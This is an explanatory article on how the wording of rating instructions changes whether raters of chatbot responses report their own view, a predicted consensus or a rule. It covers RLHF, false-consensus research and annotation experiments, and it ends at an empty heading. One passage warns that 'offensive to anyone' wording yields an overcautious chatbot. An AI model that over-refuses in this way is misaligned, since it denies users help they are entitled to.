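# Do raters of AI responses report their own judgment or the consensus they expect?

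## What a preference label can report

Preference data record which of two or more AI responses a person judged better. Chatbot developers collect them in large quantities because most people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to specify in code what makes an answer helpful or harmless. Raters, who make these judgments for pay or by invitation, are also called annotators, labelers or crowdworkers.

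A rater who is unsure what the job requires may choose the response that most people would like, the one that the written guidelines favor, or the one that the employer seems to want. Developers usually treat each pick as the rater's own preference, but the record looks the same whatever the rater's reason. How much this matters depends on how developers use the records.

### From comparisons to a trained model

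A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, so it reproduces the patterns in that text, including harmful ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main method for steering the model after that. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes RLHF in four steps. First, raters compare or rank responses by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if several raters judged the same responses, the developer combines their judgments, for instance by majority vote. Third, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give responses scores that match the raters' choices. Fourth, the developer uses reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring responses more often. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, trains on the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model.

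The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula much older than chatbots. It gives the probability that a rater picks response A over response B:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point gives A about 73%, and a lead of 3 points about 95%. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, because the probability depends only on the difference between them.

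Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For a single pair of responses taken alone, if a share p of the raters picked A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(p / (1 − p)), because the formula then returns exactly p. Near-unanimous choices therefore produce a large gap and split choices a small one, whatever the raters' reasons for choosing.

### Four answers behind one click

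A rater's *own answer* is their judgment of the responses. A *predicted answer* is what the rater thinks some other group would say, given as a single choice or as percentages. That group is called the reference group, and it might be the other raters in the study or the adults of a country. A *public-interest answer* is the rater's own judgment of which response would be best for everyone. The rater may think that response is one few people would enjoy reading, so a public-interest answer is not a prediction, though it is easy to mistake for one. In a *rule answer*, the rater applies a written policy or the employer's known wishes, whether or not they agree with them.

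Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to eat meat, and a vegetarian rater has to pick the best of four responses. Response A argues that it is wrong, and Response B argues that it isn't. Response C gives the strongest arguments on both sides and leaves the conclusion to the user. Response D declines to discuss the morality and offers facts about nutrition and farming. The rater's pick depends on which question she thinks she is answering.

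| Kind of answer | Question in the rater's mind | Pick | Her reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Which response do I judge best? | A | She finds the argument sound |
| Predicted | Which would most adults in my country pick? | B | Most of them eat meat |
| Public-interest | Which would be best for everyone? | C | She does not want a system with millions of users to push a moral view, even hers |
| Rule | Which one fits the guidelines? | D | The guidelines tell the chatbot to stay out of moral controversies |

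None of these picks is careless or dishonest. The common format shows two responses per comparison, so a rater has only two possible clicks for four kinds of answer. If the same rater sees only A and C, she might click C because she thinks it better serves the public interest, because she guesses meat-eaters would find it easier to accept, or because she reads the guidelines as favoring it. Nobody can tell which from the dataset unless the instructions specified which kind of answer to give.

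Rating instructions often do not specify which kind of judgment raters should give. Coyne offers sample wordings that favor one kind or another. "Which best fits company policy?" calls for an answer based on rules. A question about whether most people would find a response offensive calls for a prediction, and one about whether the system should be able to produce it comes close to calling for a judgment about the public interest. A request simply to evaluate whether a response is offensive is compatible with all three. Coyne's real-world example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project in which raters were told to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. A rater could take that to mean by company policy, by their own sense of the three words, or by community standards. Coyne suspects that such confusion partly explains why raters so often disagree with one another. This is plausible,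 but it is inferred from the text of the instructions rather than from asking raters how they read them.

### Style, accuracy and values

The four answers sometimes agree. If two responses differ only in that one gets a date wrong, a rater who knows the date will prefer the correct response, will probably expect other informed people to prefer it too, and will find no guideline that favors the error. Mixing up the kinds of answer does little harm in such cases, unless the rater thinks most people share a misconception.

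On matters of style, a rater may prefer short answers but believe that most users prefer long ones. A label reporting the rater's own preference would then conflict with one reporting the expected consensus, but only over taste, and confusing the two would probably lead to a chatbot whose answers are too long. Value judgments, such as whether a response about abortion is fair or a joke about a religion is acceptable, depend on moral and political commitments, which differ from person to person. A developer who collects labels on such questions may want to know how much people disagree, and a rater who reports the expected majority view removes that information.

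Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar distinction. They accept that comparisons between clearly better and clearly worse responses probably capture stable preferences. They doubt that judgments of political neutrality, harmfulness or emotional support do, because raters may make up a view on the spot or interpret the criterion differently. For example, "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. When they dropped the raters whose answers were least consistent, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Raters can be inconsistent for many reasons, so this figure does not measure how many were predicting other people's answers. It does suggest another problem, which is that raters with no view still have to choose an answer, and those answers are noise whatever the instructions ask for.

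### How people misjudge what others think

Predictions of other people's answers would be a tolerable substitute for people's own answers if people predicted well. Social psychologists have documented two kinds of error in such predictions, though not in studies of AI responses.

The first is the false consensus effect, in which people who hold a view give a higher estimate of how common it is than people who hold the opposite view. People can show the effect even when they know their view is rare. *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) gives the example of a man who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers. He knows that few people would join him, but he thinks the act is less odd than other people do. In one of the paper's studies, an experimenter asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at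 Joe's" or "Repent". The students privately agreed or refused, and then estimated how many others would agree. Those who had agreed estimated 62.2% on average, and those who had refused estimated 33.0%. In fact 60% agreed, so nearly all of the error came from the students who had refused.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that this need not be egotism. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) sets out the argument that one's own response is a sample of one from the population, which is still evidence. A person who draws a blue chip from an urn of unknown contents should guess a higher share of blue chips than a person who has drawn nothing. The effect of one observation can be large. If someone has no idea how common a view is and treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then by Bayes's rule their estimate should move to two-thirds after observing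 one person who holds the view, or to one-third after observing one who rejects it. That 33-point gap involves no irrationality, and it is slightly larger than the 29-point gap between the two groups of students with the sandwich boards.

Most people, however, know something about their peers, so their own response should count for less than this. Krueger and Clement tested whether it does. They had 122 Brown University undergraduates agree or disagree with 40 statements from a personality inventory and estimate what percentage of people would agree with each, then compared the estimates with known rates of agreement. Relative to the true figures, students' estimates were still higher for statements they had endorsed (the average correlation between endorsement and error was 0.16). Warning students about the bias did not remove it, and neither did showing them the true figure after every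 estimate. In another experiment, the bias persisted even when students had seen the unanimous responses of 20 randomly chosen people. So Dawes was right that some projection is sensible, but people project too much, and a rater's prediction will usually partly reflect the rater's own view.

Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which most members of a group misjudge what most members privately think. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, distinguishes it statistically from false consensus. False consensus is a correlation between people's own views and their estimates of others' views, while pluralistic ignorance is a gap between the group's average estimate of its members' views and their actual views. Both can occur at once, since everyone can overestimate how common a view is while those who hold it give higher estimates than those who don't.

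The standard modern example is Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller's 1993 study of attitudes to campus drinking. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) reports that students in the study rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking on campus than both the average student and their own friends. In a representative group, students cannot on average be less comfortable than the average student. In an earlier survey by Perkins and Berkowitz, which Schroeder and Prentice also describe, fewer than 20% of students chose one of the two most permissive statements about drinking as their own view, while over 60% chose one of those two as the general attitude on campus.

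An older case is closer to a rating task because people acted on their mistaken estimate of others' views when they recorded a choice. Miller recounts a survey of college students by Daniel Katz from around 1930. Most White fraternity members privately had no objection to admitting racial minorities, but they consistently voted to exclude them because they thought most other members objected. Treating those votes as preference data would have led to the opposite conclusion from what most of the voters privately thought.

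### One hundred raters

A hypothetical example shows how the same error affects a reward model. One hundred raters compare responses A and B to a contested prompt. Sixty prefer A and forty prefer B, but all one hundred believe 70% of people prefer B.

If everyone gives an own answer, the labels split 60 to 40 for A. The best-fitting score gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41 in A's favor. That is a modest lead, as it should be for a response that two in five raters liked less. (A developer who first reduces the labels to one majority vote throws away the forty dissenters, but at least the right response wins.)

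Now suppose that all one hundred raters click the response they expect most people to prefer, and that they all choose B. To match these labels exactly, the formula would have to give B a probability of 100%, which no finite gap in scores can produce. A lead of 5 points gives 99.3% and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%, so each further point fits the data slightly better. In practice the gap stays finite because developers stop training early or penalize extreme scores, and because a reward model also has to fit many other comparisons. But these labels only push the gap wider. Reinforcement learning then steers the chatbot toward B, the response that most of the raters liked less, because the labels look like unanimous agreement.

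Asking raters for percentages would make the result less extreme, but it would still be wrong. If the developer fitted the scores to the raters' shared estimate of 70%, B would lead by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The labels would again show a divided public, but with the majority on the wrong side.

The majority can flip even if only some raters predict the consensus. The forty who prefer B click B whether they report their own judgment or their prediction, so the result depends on how many of the other sixty switch to B. If eleven do, B wins 51 to 49. Paying raters for agreeing with each other would give those sixty a reason to switch.

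Ross and colleagues' data contain a real case of this kind. They asked 80 students to imagine a speeding ticket with errors in its details, and 43 said they would contest it in court, while 37 would pay the $20. Yet both groups on average expected paying to be the more common choice. Those who would contest estimated that 51.7% of their peers would pay, and those who would pay estimated 71.8%. The first estimate is so close to half that many of the 43 must have expected most peers to contest, but only four of them would have had to name paying as the majority choice to reverse the result. On the sandwich-board question, each group on average expected its own choice to be more common, so asking students what most people would do would have produced roughly the same split as asking what they themselves had decided.

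## Choosing whose judgment the labels should carry

Before writing any instructions, a developer has to decide whether the chatbot should learn from the developer's own judgment, that of people who know the subject, or that of a wider public. Coyne describes three roles for raters (extension, evidence and authority) and argues that each needs different people, questions, quality checks and ways of combining answers. A developer who hasn't chosen a role may combine methods suited to different ones, for instance by recruiting a representative sample of the public and then dropping everyone who disagrees with the company's staff.

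### Three roles for raters

In the extension role, raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any answer they think is wrong. The developer should therefore hire people who tend to judge as the designers do, and can let go of those who diverge too much. Questions about company policy suit this role because the developer wants raters to apply its rules. The obvious way to check quality is to compare raters' answers with gold labels, which the designers write in advance for some items. Agreement among raters is also informative, since they all have the same target. Disagreement is mostly noise, so a majority vote loses little information.

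In the evidence role, raters tell the designers something they don't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a response gives the right dose of a medication. The designers then need raters with relevant knowledge, and Coyne suggests appealing to that knowledge by asking, "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" Raters who know the subject should converge, so agreement is again a reasonable check. A majority vote is also defensible, because pooling independent judgments cancels out some of the mistakes. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 84% of the time. If they instead report what they expect the others to say, their judgments are no longer independent, and much of that gain disappears.

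Raters can also provide evidence about what a community believes, such as whether it would find a response offensive. Coyne recommends keeping the percentages in this case, because the developer is trying to measure how opinion is split. Gold labels and agreement scores are the wrong checks, since answers should differ when the community is divided.

In the authority role, the least familiar one, raters decide how the system should behave, and the developer follows their decision because of who they are, whether or not it is independently correct. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A single rater lacks this authority, but a group can gain it if the developer chooses its members at random or makes them representative of the population, and agrees to defer to them. Suitable questions make clear how the answers will be used ("Do you think the system should not be able to produce this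 output?") or ask raters, as representatives of the community, how they would weigh helpfulness against harmfulness. Removing raters for disagreeing with each other or with the staff would defeat the purpose. How to combine their answers is a question of fairness. Coyne starts from majority rule, which people on the losing side may accept if they have a chance of winning other votes, but a developer might also have reason to give a minority group extra weight.

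A role describes what the developer does with a label, and it doesn't settle what the rater should report. In the authority role, the rater could give a public-interest answer, but Coyne thinks simply asking raters which response they prefer, which calls for their own answer, can also be an exercise of authority. Addressing raters as representatives is riskier, because a conscientious representative might think her job is to report her neighbors' views, which would make her answer a prediction.

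Coyne chooses between the roles by looking at the standard raters have to apply. Questions whose answers don't depend on what anyone believes call for evidence about facts. Whether it is offensive to repeat the offensive words in a popular song depends on community standards, so it calls for evidence about the community. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and nothing independent settles the matter, the choice is between extension and authority. Coyne leaves tone to the designers, since the chatbot is their product and nobody else has much of a claim to decide how chirpy it should be. Coyne leaves political controversies to representative raters, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Although who won is a factual question, whether to refuse is a question of democratic legitimacy.

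One advantage of the extension role is that it leaves the developer plainly responsible for the result. Coyne warns about companies that advertise the judgment of experts or the public while keeping control through screening and gold labels. A company that does this appears less responsible for harm, even though it still bears most of the responsibility.

A developer who stops checking whether raters agree with each other still has to catch careless ones, and can do this by checking whether each rater makes the same choices twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it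 "slightly better". This kind of check doesn't penalize unusual opinions, but it can't detect a rater who consistently reports the view they expect the majority to hold.

### Two ways to learn what a community thinks

Coyne sees two ways to collect labels that are meant to be evidence about a community. The developer can recruit a representative sample, ask each person for their own answer, and tally the answers. Or the developer can find people who are good at detecting what the community thinks and ask them to predict its answers. Coyne treats the representative sample as the default but leaves both options open.

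The main drawback of counting raters' own answers is that each comparison needs many raters. If the public is evenly split, the typical error of a random sample of n people is about 50/√n percentage points, or 3 points for 300 people and 16 points for ten. With ten raters, a response that 60% of the public prefers will fail to win a majority in about 37% of samples.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of the cost. The researchers recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, at £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. That comes to £10.50 a person, or £3,150 for 300 people, the smallest census-matched sample they could use. That is modest for a survey, but each participant held only about six conversations with chatbots and wrote their own prompts. Having 300 people judge each of 10,000 comparisons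 would require three million judgments.

One well-informed observer can estimate a percentage for every item, but errors shared by all the observers don't average out. If they all overestimate support for a view by 10 points, hiring more of them will never bring the error below 10 points, and asking 25 randomly chosen members of the public for their own views would be about as accurate. In Ross and colleagues' sandwich-board study, the students who refused to wear the board underestimated how many would agree by 27 points. Asking three or four random students for their own decisions would typically have produced an error of about that size.

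Raters' own answers are therefore the safer choice on moral and political questions, where people often misjudge each other and the developer usually cares about the size of the minority. Predictions make more sense for large numbers of low-stakes items, or when the developer can't reach the community. Kirk and colleagues could get census-matched samples only for the UK and the US, and even those were somewhat skewed. Outside those two countries, Prolific's workers were concentrated in Europe and North America. A developer who has to rely on observers can at least ask a proper sample of the community for their own answers on a few dozen items and see how far off the observers are.

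### What published instructions ask for

Published instructions differ a good deal in the kind of answer they request. Two sets from 2022 are no longer current but influenced later practice. These are OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT and Anthropic's in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The AI researcher Nathan Lambert adapted parts of OpenAI's version for his short *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023). Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in late 2023, focusing on values and controversial subjects.

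Among newer datasets, Community Alignment has the most explicit wording. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected it, mostly at Meta, and describe it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains 233,319 comparisons by raters in five countries. For contrast, the table also includes Google's guidelines for its search raters, as quoted in Search Engine Land's *Google search quality guidelines update emphasizes users of diverse backgrounds*.

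| Instructions | What raters should do | Kind of answer | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless"; in borderline cases, ask which one they would rather receive from a customer assistant | Rule, then own | Whose idea of harm counts |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | "Use your overall judgment" to pick the more helpful and honest response, and never reward certain faults | Own, within rules | What to do if they disagree with a rule |
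| Lambert, 2023 | Pick "whatever answer you personally find more useful" | Own | Whether a useful but harmful answer should win |
| Kirk and colleagues, 2023 | Move a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", with no guidelines on what makes a response good | Own, by implication | Terrible or perfect for whom |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value" | Own | Whether to pick the response they would like for themselves or the one they would want everyone to get |
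| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 2026 | Pick the answer they would prefer to receive | Own | How to weigh accuracy against taste |
| Google, quoted by Search Engine Land | Represent "People in their Rating Locale" and follow the guidelines, not personal opinions | Predicted and rule | Which people to represent when they disagree |

OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to apply the company's priorities, but to consult their own wishes in borderline cases. For the training data, it told raters to put helpfulness first. In the final evaluations, where the table's wording comes from, truthfulness and harmlessness usually took priority over helpfulness. Both sets of priorities were the company's, which fits the extension role. In a passage that Coyne quotes, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. OpenAI also screened applicants partly for agreement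 with its researchers.

Coyne places Anthropic's project in the evidence role because its researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. The detailed instructions did contain some rules, such as never rewarding invented facts and preferring a polite refusal when a request is highly inappropriate. Anthropic also discussed difficult cases with raters in a shared chat channel, which Coyne thinks made their judgments less independent.

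Anthropic's raters could more easily give their own judgment because they chatted with the model and judged replies to their own requests. They could ask whether a response had tried to "help me". Lambert's raters received prompts that someone else had written. A rater can say which answer to a stranger's question is more useful to her personally, but if she has no use for either, she may start to predict what that one person would want. Lambert's document tells raters to do light research on unfamiliar topics or skip the task, which helps when a rater lacks knowledge but not when she has no use for the answers.

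Raters with no preference probably also report predictions, since guessing what most people would pick is a natural way to break a tie. Lambert's scale runs from 1 to 8 with no midpoint, so a rater who sees a tie still has to record a slight preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offers "about the same" as an option. Bai and colleagues told raters to choose a button near the middle when two responses were equally good or bad, and left comparisons with the weakest preferences out of the dataset.

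Zhang and colleagues rule out both predictions and attempts to please the employer by telling raters, under the heading "Personal Opinion Only", to rely on their own preferences and not be influenced by social media trends or news articles. But they also point out that raters can only choose among the responses on the screen, a problem no such instruction can fix. If a religious rater sees two secular responses, her honest choice between them reveals little about what she values. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and found wide differences in the values people preferred in chatbot responses, for instance between religious and secular advice. The English responses of 21 language models covered only 41% of those preferences. When a model generated four responses to the same prompt in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the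 time on average. Asking for four responses with diverse values in a single request raised this to 60%.

Google asks its raters for nearly the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues ask for. Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (May 2019) included a section headed "Raters Must Represent the User". A later edition changed "the User" to "People in their Rating Locale" and added that ratings should not rest on personal opinions, preferences, religious beliefs or political views. Google made a minor update in 2025 and told Search Engine Land that the overall guidance to raters had not changed. The rule suits Google's purpose, because raters often compare search results from the current system with results from a proposed improvement to show which better serves people who type that query. A rater's own politics would bias that comparison. But someone who learned the job under these guidelines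 might keep answering on behalf of others in a project where she is asked for her own opinion.

### Can one label serve several roles?

If the designers, the experts and the public would all reject a response, one label can represent all of them, whichever role the raters have. Coyne also accepts that some roles can be combined. We accept a jury's verdict partly because the jurors have considered the evidence and partly because they were randomly selected, and raters could have evidence and authority in the same way. Extension and evidence can also be combined if the designers want to follow the community's view, because the raters then have only one target. Otherwise the two standards compete. Extension and authority can never be combined, because training raters to match the designers removes the independence that would make them representatives.

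Coyne proposes splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the annotator role that suits each one. Pharmacists could check doses, a representative sample could judge offensiveness, and raters trained by the company could judge tone. "Helpful" would also need splitting, since it covers correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. This costs more, and it leaves open how to weigh the dimensions when they conflict. Coyne replies that giving a single overall label also involves weighing them, but implicitly, and that the developer can assign the weighting to designers, experts or representatives.

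An overall label has the advantage of recording how people make these trade-offs. For that reason, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) asked 16 raters for a single choice between two AI-written research reports. It described four dimensions to consider and held a calibration session so that raters would interpret them the same way, but deliberately set no fixed weights. A developer who splits the task and still wants this information has to ask an overall question too.

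Other recent projects do split the task. In *PADMÉ* (2026), raters comparing two conversations with AI agents were told to "Judge one criterion, and nothing else", so a conversation in which the agent failed its task could still win. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 raters recruited from a university saw pairs of answers from a discussion platform, one written by a person and one by an AI model. They said which looked more like a real user's work and, separately, which they would prefer to like or endorse.

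Rating each criterion separately prevents a rater from mixing up politeness and accuracy, but she can still confuse her own view with other people's, so each question still has to specify whose judgment to report.

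## What experiments on question wording show

The cleanest way to measure the effect of wording is to give different groups of raters the same items and change only the question. Researchers have run such experiments on hateful posts, rule violations and moves in a simple game, and survey researchers have compared questions about oneself with questions about other people. There is much less evidence from chatbot responses.

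### Own view or written rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing the distinction between own answers and rule answers. The researchers recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Each person labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

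| Group | Question | Further guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own view | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Disregard whether other people would find it hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Full rule | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines; disregard personal feelings | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | Same as the full-rule group | Hate speech is abusive and targets a protected group or its members | 72.5% | 0.15 |

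Average agreement is the share of pairs of raters who gave a post the same label. Fleiss' kappa corrects this for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means raters agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree. The published figures for the own-view group imply a chance agreement of about 67%, which is what random labeling would produce if about 80% of all labels were the same. An agreement of 74% is therefore only about 7 percentage points above chance. When 20 raters split 17 to 3 on a post, 73% of pairs agree, and when they split 19 to 1, 90% of pairs agree.

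Detailed guidelines nearly eliminated disagreement, but asking about "the criteria for hate speech" with only a short definition did not reduce it. Raters given the short definition and raters asked for their own view also didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that raters who get little guidance tend to rely on their own views. This is reasonable, but agreement figures can't prove it. Raters who were guessing what most people think would also disagree about borderline posts, especially since such guesses lean toward the rater's own view. The experiment had no comparison group that predicted other people's answers.

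Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary posts, because the researchers used only posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one. They also recruited equal numbers of men and women in the hope of more disagreement. The comparison between the full-rule and short-definition groups is slightly confounded, because only the full-rule group read a sentence telling them to disregard personal feelings. That one sentence seems unlikely to account for the rise in kappa from 0.15 to 0.78.

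Dataset creators often don't say whether they want raters to give their own views or apply a written rule. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 English-language datasets of hate speech and other abuse. They judged that four leaned toward raters' own views, five toward a written rule, and two not clearly either way. None of the teams behind those first four datasets had said outright that they wanted subjective answers.

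### Noticing a feature or judging a violation

A developer who wants to know whether something breaks a rule might take a shortcut by asking raters simple factual questions and letting software apply the rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this produces the same labels as asking raters about the rule directly. The study used four fictional rules, which were a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's dog policy, and guidelines for an online forum. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

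Some raters said whether each of the three features was present in an item, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation whenever a rater reported at least one feature. Other raters read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their verdict. Each rule had 2,000 items, and 20 raters judged each item in each condition.

The factual questions produced more violations in all four settings, even though the two methods should give the same result because the rule depends only on the features. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and forum comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals. Among meals whose features raters disagreed about, it was significant for 63%.

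Part of the gap could come from accumulated errors. If a rater wrongly reports each absent feature 5% of the time, a rule with three features will flag about 14% of harmless items (1 − 0.95³). But this can't be the whole explanation, because raters judging violations also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. The gap also persisted when the researchers told the feature raters what the judgment was for, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. Neither asking about compliance instead of violation nor reversing the order of verdict and reasons made a significant difference. The cause is still unknown, but perhaps people demand more evidence when their answer amounts to an accusation.

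The gap carried over to trained models. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against new verdicts from people who had read the rule. Models trained on feature labels were less accurate and flagged too many items. Using feature labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20 to 40% noise to the labels or throwing away 50 to 95% of the data. On forum comments, switching a small language model from feature labels to direct verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5%, while moving to a larger model and keeping the feature labels improved it by 2.1%.

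In this test, the direct verdicts count as correct, but a company that wants its policy enforced to the letter might prefer the stricter feature labels. Both questions are about the rater's own reading of the item, so the experiment is not evidence about whether raters predict other people's judgments. It is still relevant to how developers ask about harmful responses. Coyne's question, whether the system should be able to produce an output, is a direct request for a verdict. If Balagopalan and colleagues' result extends to chatbots, a developer who asks only whether an output is offensive and penalizes every output that gets a yes will penalize more than the raters would have wanted.

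### Offensive to you, to anyone or to most people

Questions about offensiveness also differ in whose offense they ask about. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked Mechanical Turk workers whether each of 1,351 tweets was offensive to them and whether it could be seen as offensive to anyone. Five workers rated each tweet in each version of the task. The researchers were mainly interested in tweets written in African American English, which hate-speech datasets disproportionately label as offensive. For these tweets, workers answered "yes" 26.9% of the time when asked about themselves and 42.5% of the time when asked about anyone. With "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1, the averages were 0.33 and 0.55.

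The same workers answered both questions, so this was not a randomized comparison of wordings. The gap also doesn't show that workers misjudged other people. A tweet that offends the worker offends someone, so a consistent worker can never give a lower answer to the "anyone" question than to the question about their own reaction. One offended person is enough for a yes to the "anyone" question. If 5% of people would be offended by a chatbot's joke, the right answer is yes for "anyone" and no for "most people". A developer who uses the "anyone" wording to estimate what the public finds offensive will end up with an overcautious chatbot.

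Sap and colleagues varied the information they showed with the tweet between groups of workers. One group saw the tweet's likely dialect, and another was encouraged to consider the author's likely race. Either kind of information lowered the average answer about "anyone" from 0.55 to 0.44. The average answer about the workers themselves fell significantly only when they considered race, from 0.33 to 0.25. So context can change both kinds of answer, though not always equally. The researchers caution that three-quarters of the workers identified as White and that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

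Some ethics datasets include direct predictions of what other people think. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) contains 292,000 rules of thumb about everyday behavior, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Workers estimated what share of people probably agree with each rule, using five options: under 1%, about 5–25%, about 50%, about 75–90%, and over 90%. These options can't show which side has a narrow majority, because 40% and 60% agreement are both closest to "about 50%".

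The instructions also mixed the worker's own view with the prediction. Forbes and colleagues wanted workers to classify how good or bad an action was according to the rule, even if they disagreed with it. Workers could then express their disagreement in their estimate of how many people agree with the rule. A worker who rejected a rule therefore had a reason to enter a low percentage, even if she knew that the rule was popular. The agreement question refers only to "people", although the project was about English-speaking cultures in North America and 89% of the 137 workers identified as white. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) later put nearly the same question to language models, again without naming a reference group.

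Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, built a dataset called ETHICS to test how well language models predict common moral judgments. In one part, workers ranked scenarios by how pleasant they would be from the perspective of a typical person from the US, which asks for a prediction about that population. Another part covers commonsense morality, which the paper defines as the moral standards that most people intuitively accept. That definition describes the researchers' goal, while the workers' simpler task was to write one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not.

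Hendrycks and colleagues avoided divisive topics such as capital punishment, had five other workers relabel each short scenario, and kept only the scenarios on which at least four agreed. Whether a worker reports her own view or the consensus she expects matters little when nearly everyone agrees. But five workers are too few to reliably identify such cases. If 60% of workers would call an act wrong, at least four out of five will still agree about 42% of the time, and about a fifth of those agreements will be on the minority view. The ban on divisive topics probably did more than the vote to keep disputed cases out.

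Neither Forbes and colleagues nor Hendrycks and colleagues gave a second group a different wording, so we can't tell from their datasets how much the wording affected the answers.

### When a question about others is really about oneself

People often adjust their survey answers to look good, which is called social desirability bias. To get around this, researchers can ask an indirect question about what other people think or do, hoping that respondents will project their own views onto others without embarrassment. If this worked reliably, respondents' predictions about others would reveal their own views, sometimes more honestly than their direct answers would.

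The standard reference on indirect questioning is Fisher's *Social Desirability Bias and the Validity of Indirect Questioning* (1993), which reports three consumer-research studies of whether the technique reduces social desirability bias. The American Marketing Association's *Proven and new survey techniques to obtain sensitive information from consumers* still cites it for the claim that people project their own behaviors, beliefs and evaluations onto others.

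People's answers about what others think may not reveal their own views. In a survey of US households reported in Faunalytics' *Direct Versus Indirect Questioning*, 15.6% of the public said that low meat prices mattered more to them than the well-being of farm animals, while 67.5% said that this was true of the average American. Faunalytics attributes the difference to social desirability bias, which would mean that people care less about animals than they admit. But respondents may have been answering the question as asked. Perhaps they do care about animals and believe that other people don't.

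Research on campus drinking found the same pattern of answers, but psychologists interpreted it the opposite way. Students described themselves as less permissive than their campus, and psychologists took these self-descriptions as roughly accurate and concluded that students misjudged their peers. Someone who trusted indirect questions would conclude that the students had concealed how permissive they were. Determining which interpretation is right requires evidence beyond the survey answers, such as what people buy or how much they drink, and both could be partly right.

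The 67.5% is the share of respondents who think the average American puts low prices first, which is another reason not to read it as an estimate of how many Americans do. If everyone knew the true figure, all respondents would say that the average American puts prices first when it was 55%, and none would when it was 45%. A small difference in opinion can therefore produce a large difference in answers about the average person, even if nobody projects or answers dishonestly. Asking respondents to estimate a percentage would avoid this problem, although they could still misjudge or project.

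Research on false consensus suggests that people do project their own views onto others, but too weakly for their estimates of what others think to reveal what they think themselves. In Krueger and Clement's experiments, students' own views were only weakly correlated with the errors in their estimates, which also reflected many other beliefs about people. Projection could be stronger on embarrassing subjects, where respondents have more to hide, but a developer can't assume that it is.

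Some raters probably hide unpopular opinions, for instance about a joke on religion. Asking them what most people would think is a poor solution, because it replaces an answer that may be dishonest with one whose basis is unknown. The American Marketing Association lists other ways to reduce the pressure to hide opinions, such as more neutral wording and a "prefer not to say" option. These keep the question about the rater's own view.

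### Rewording comparisons between paths and between responses

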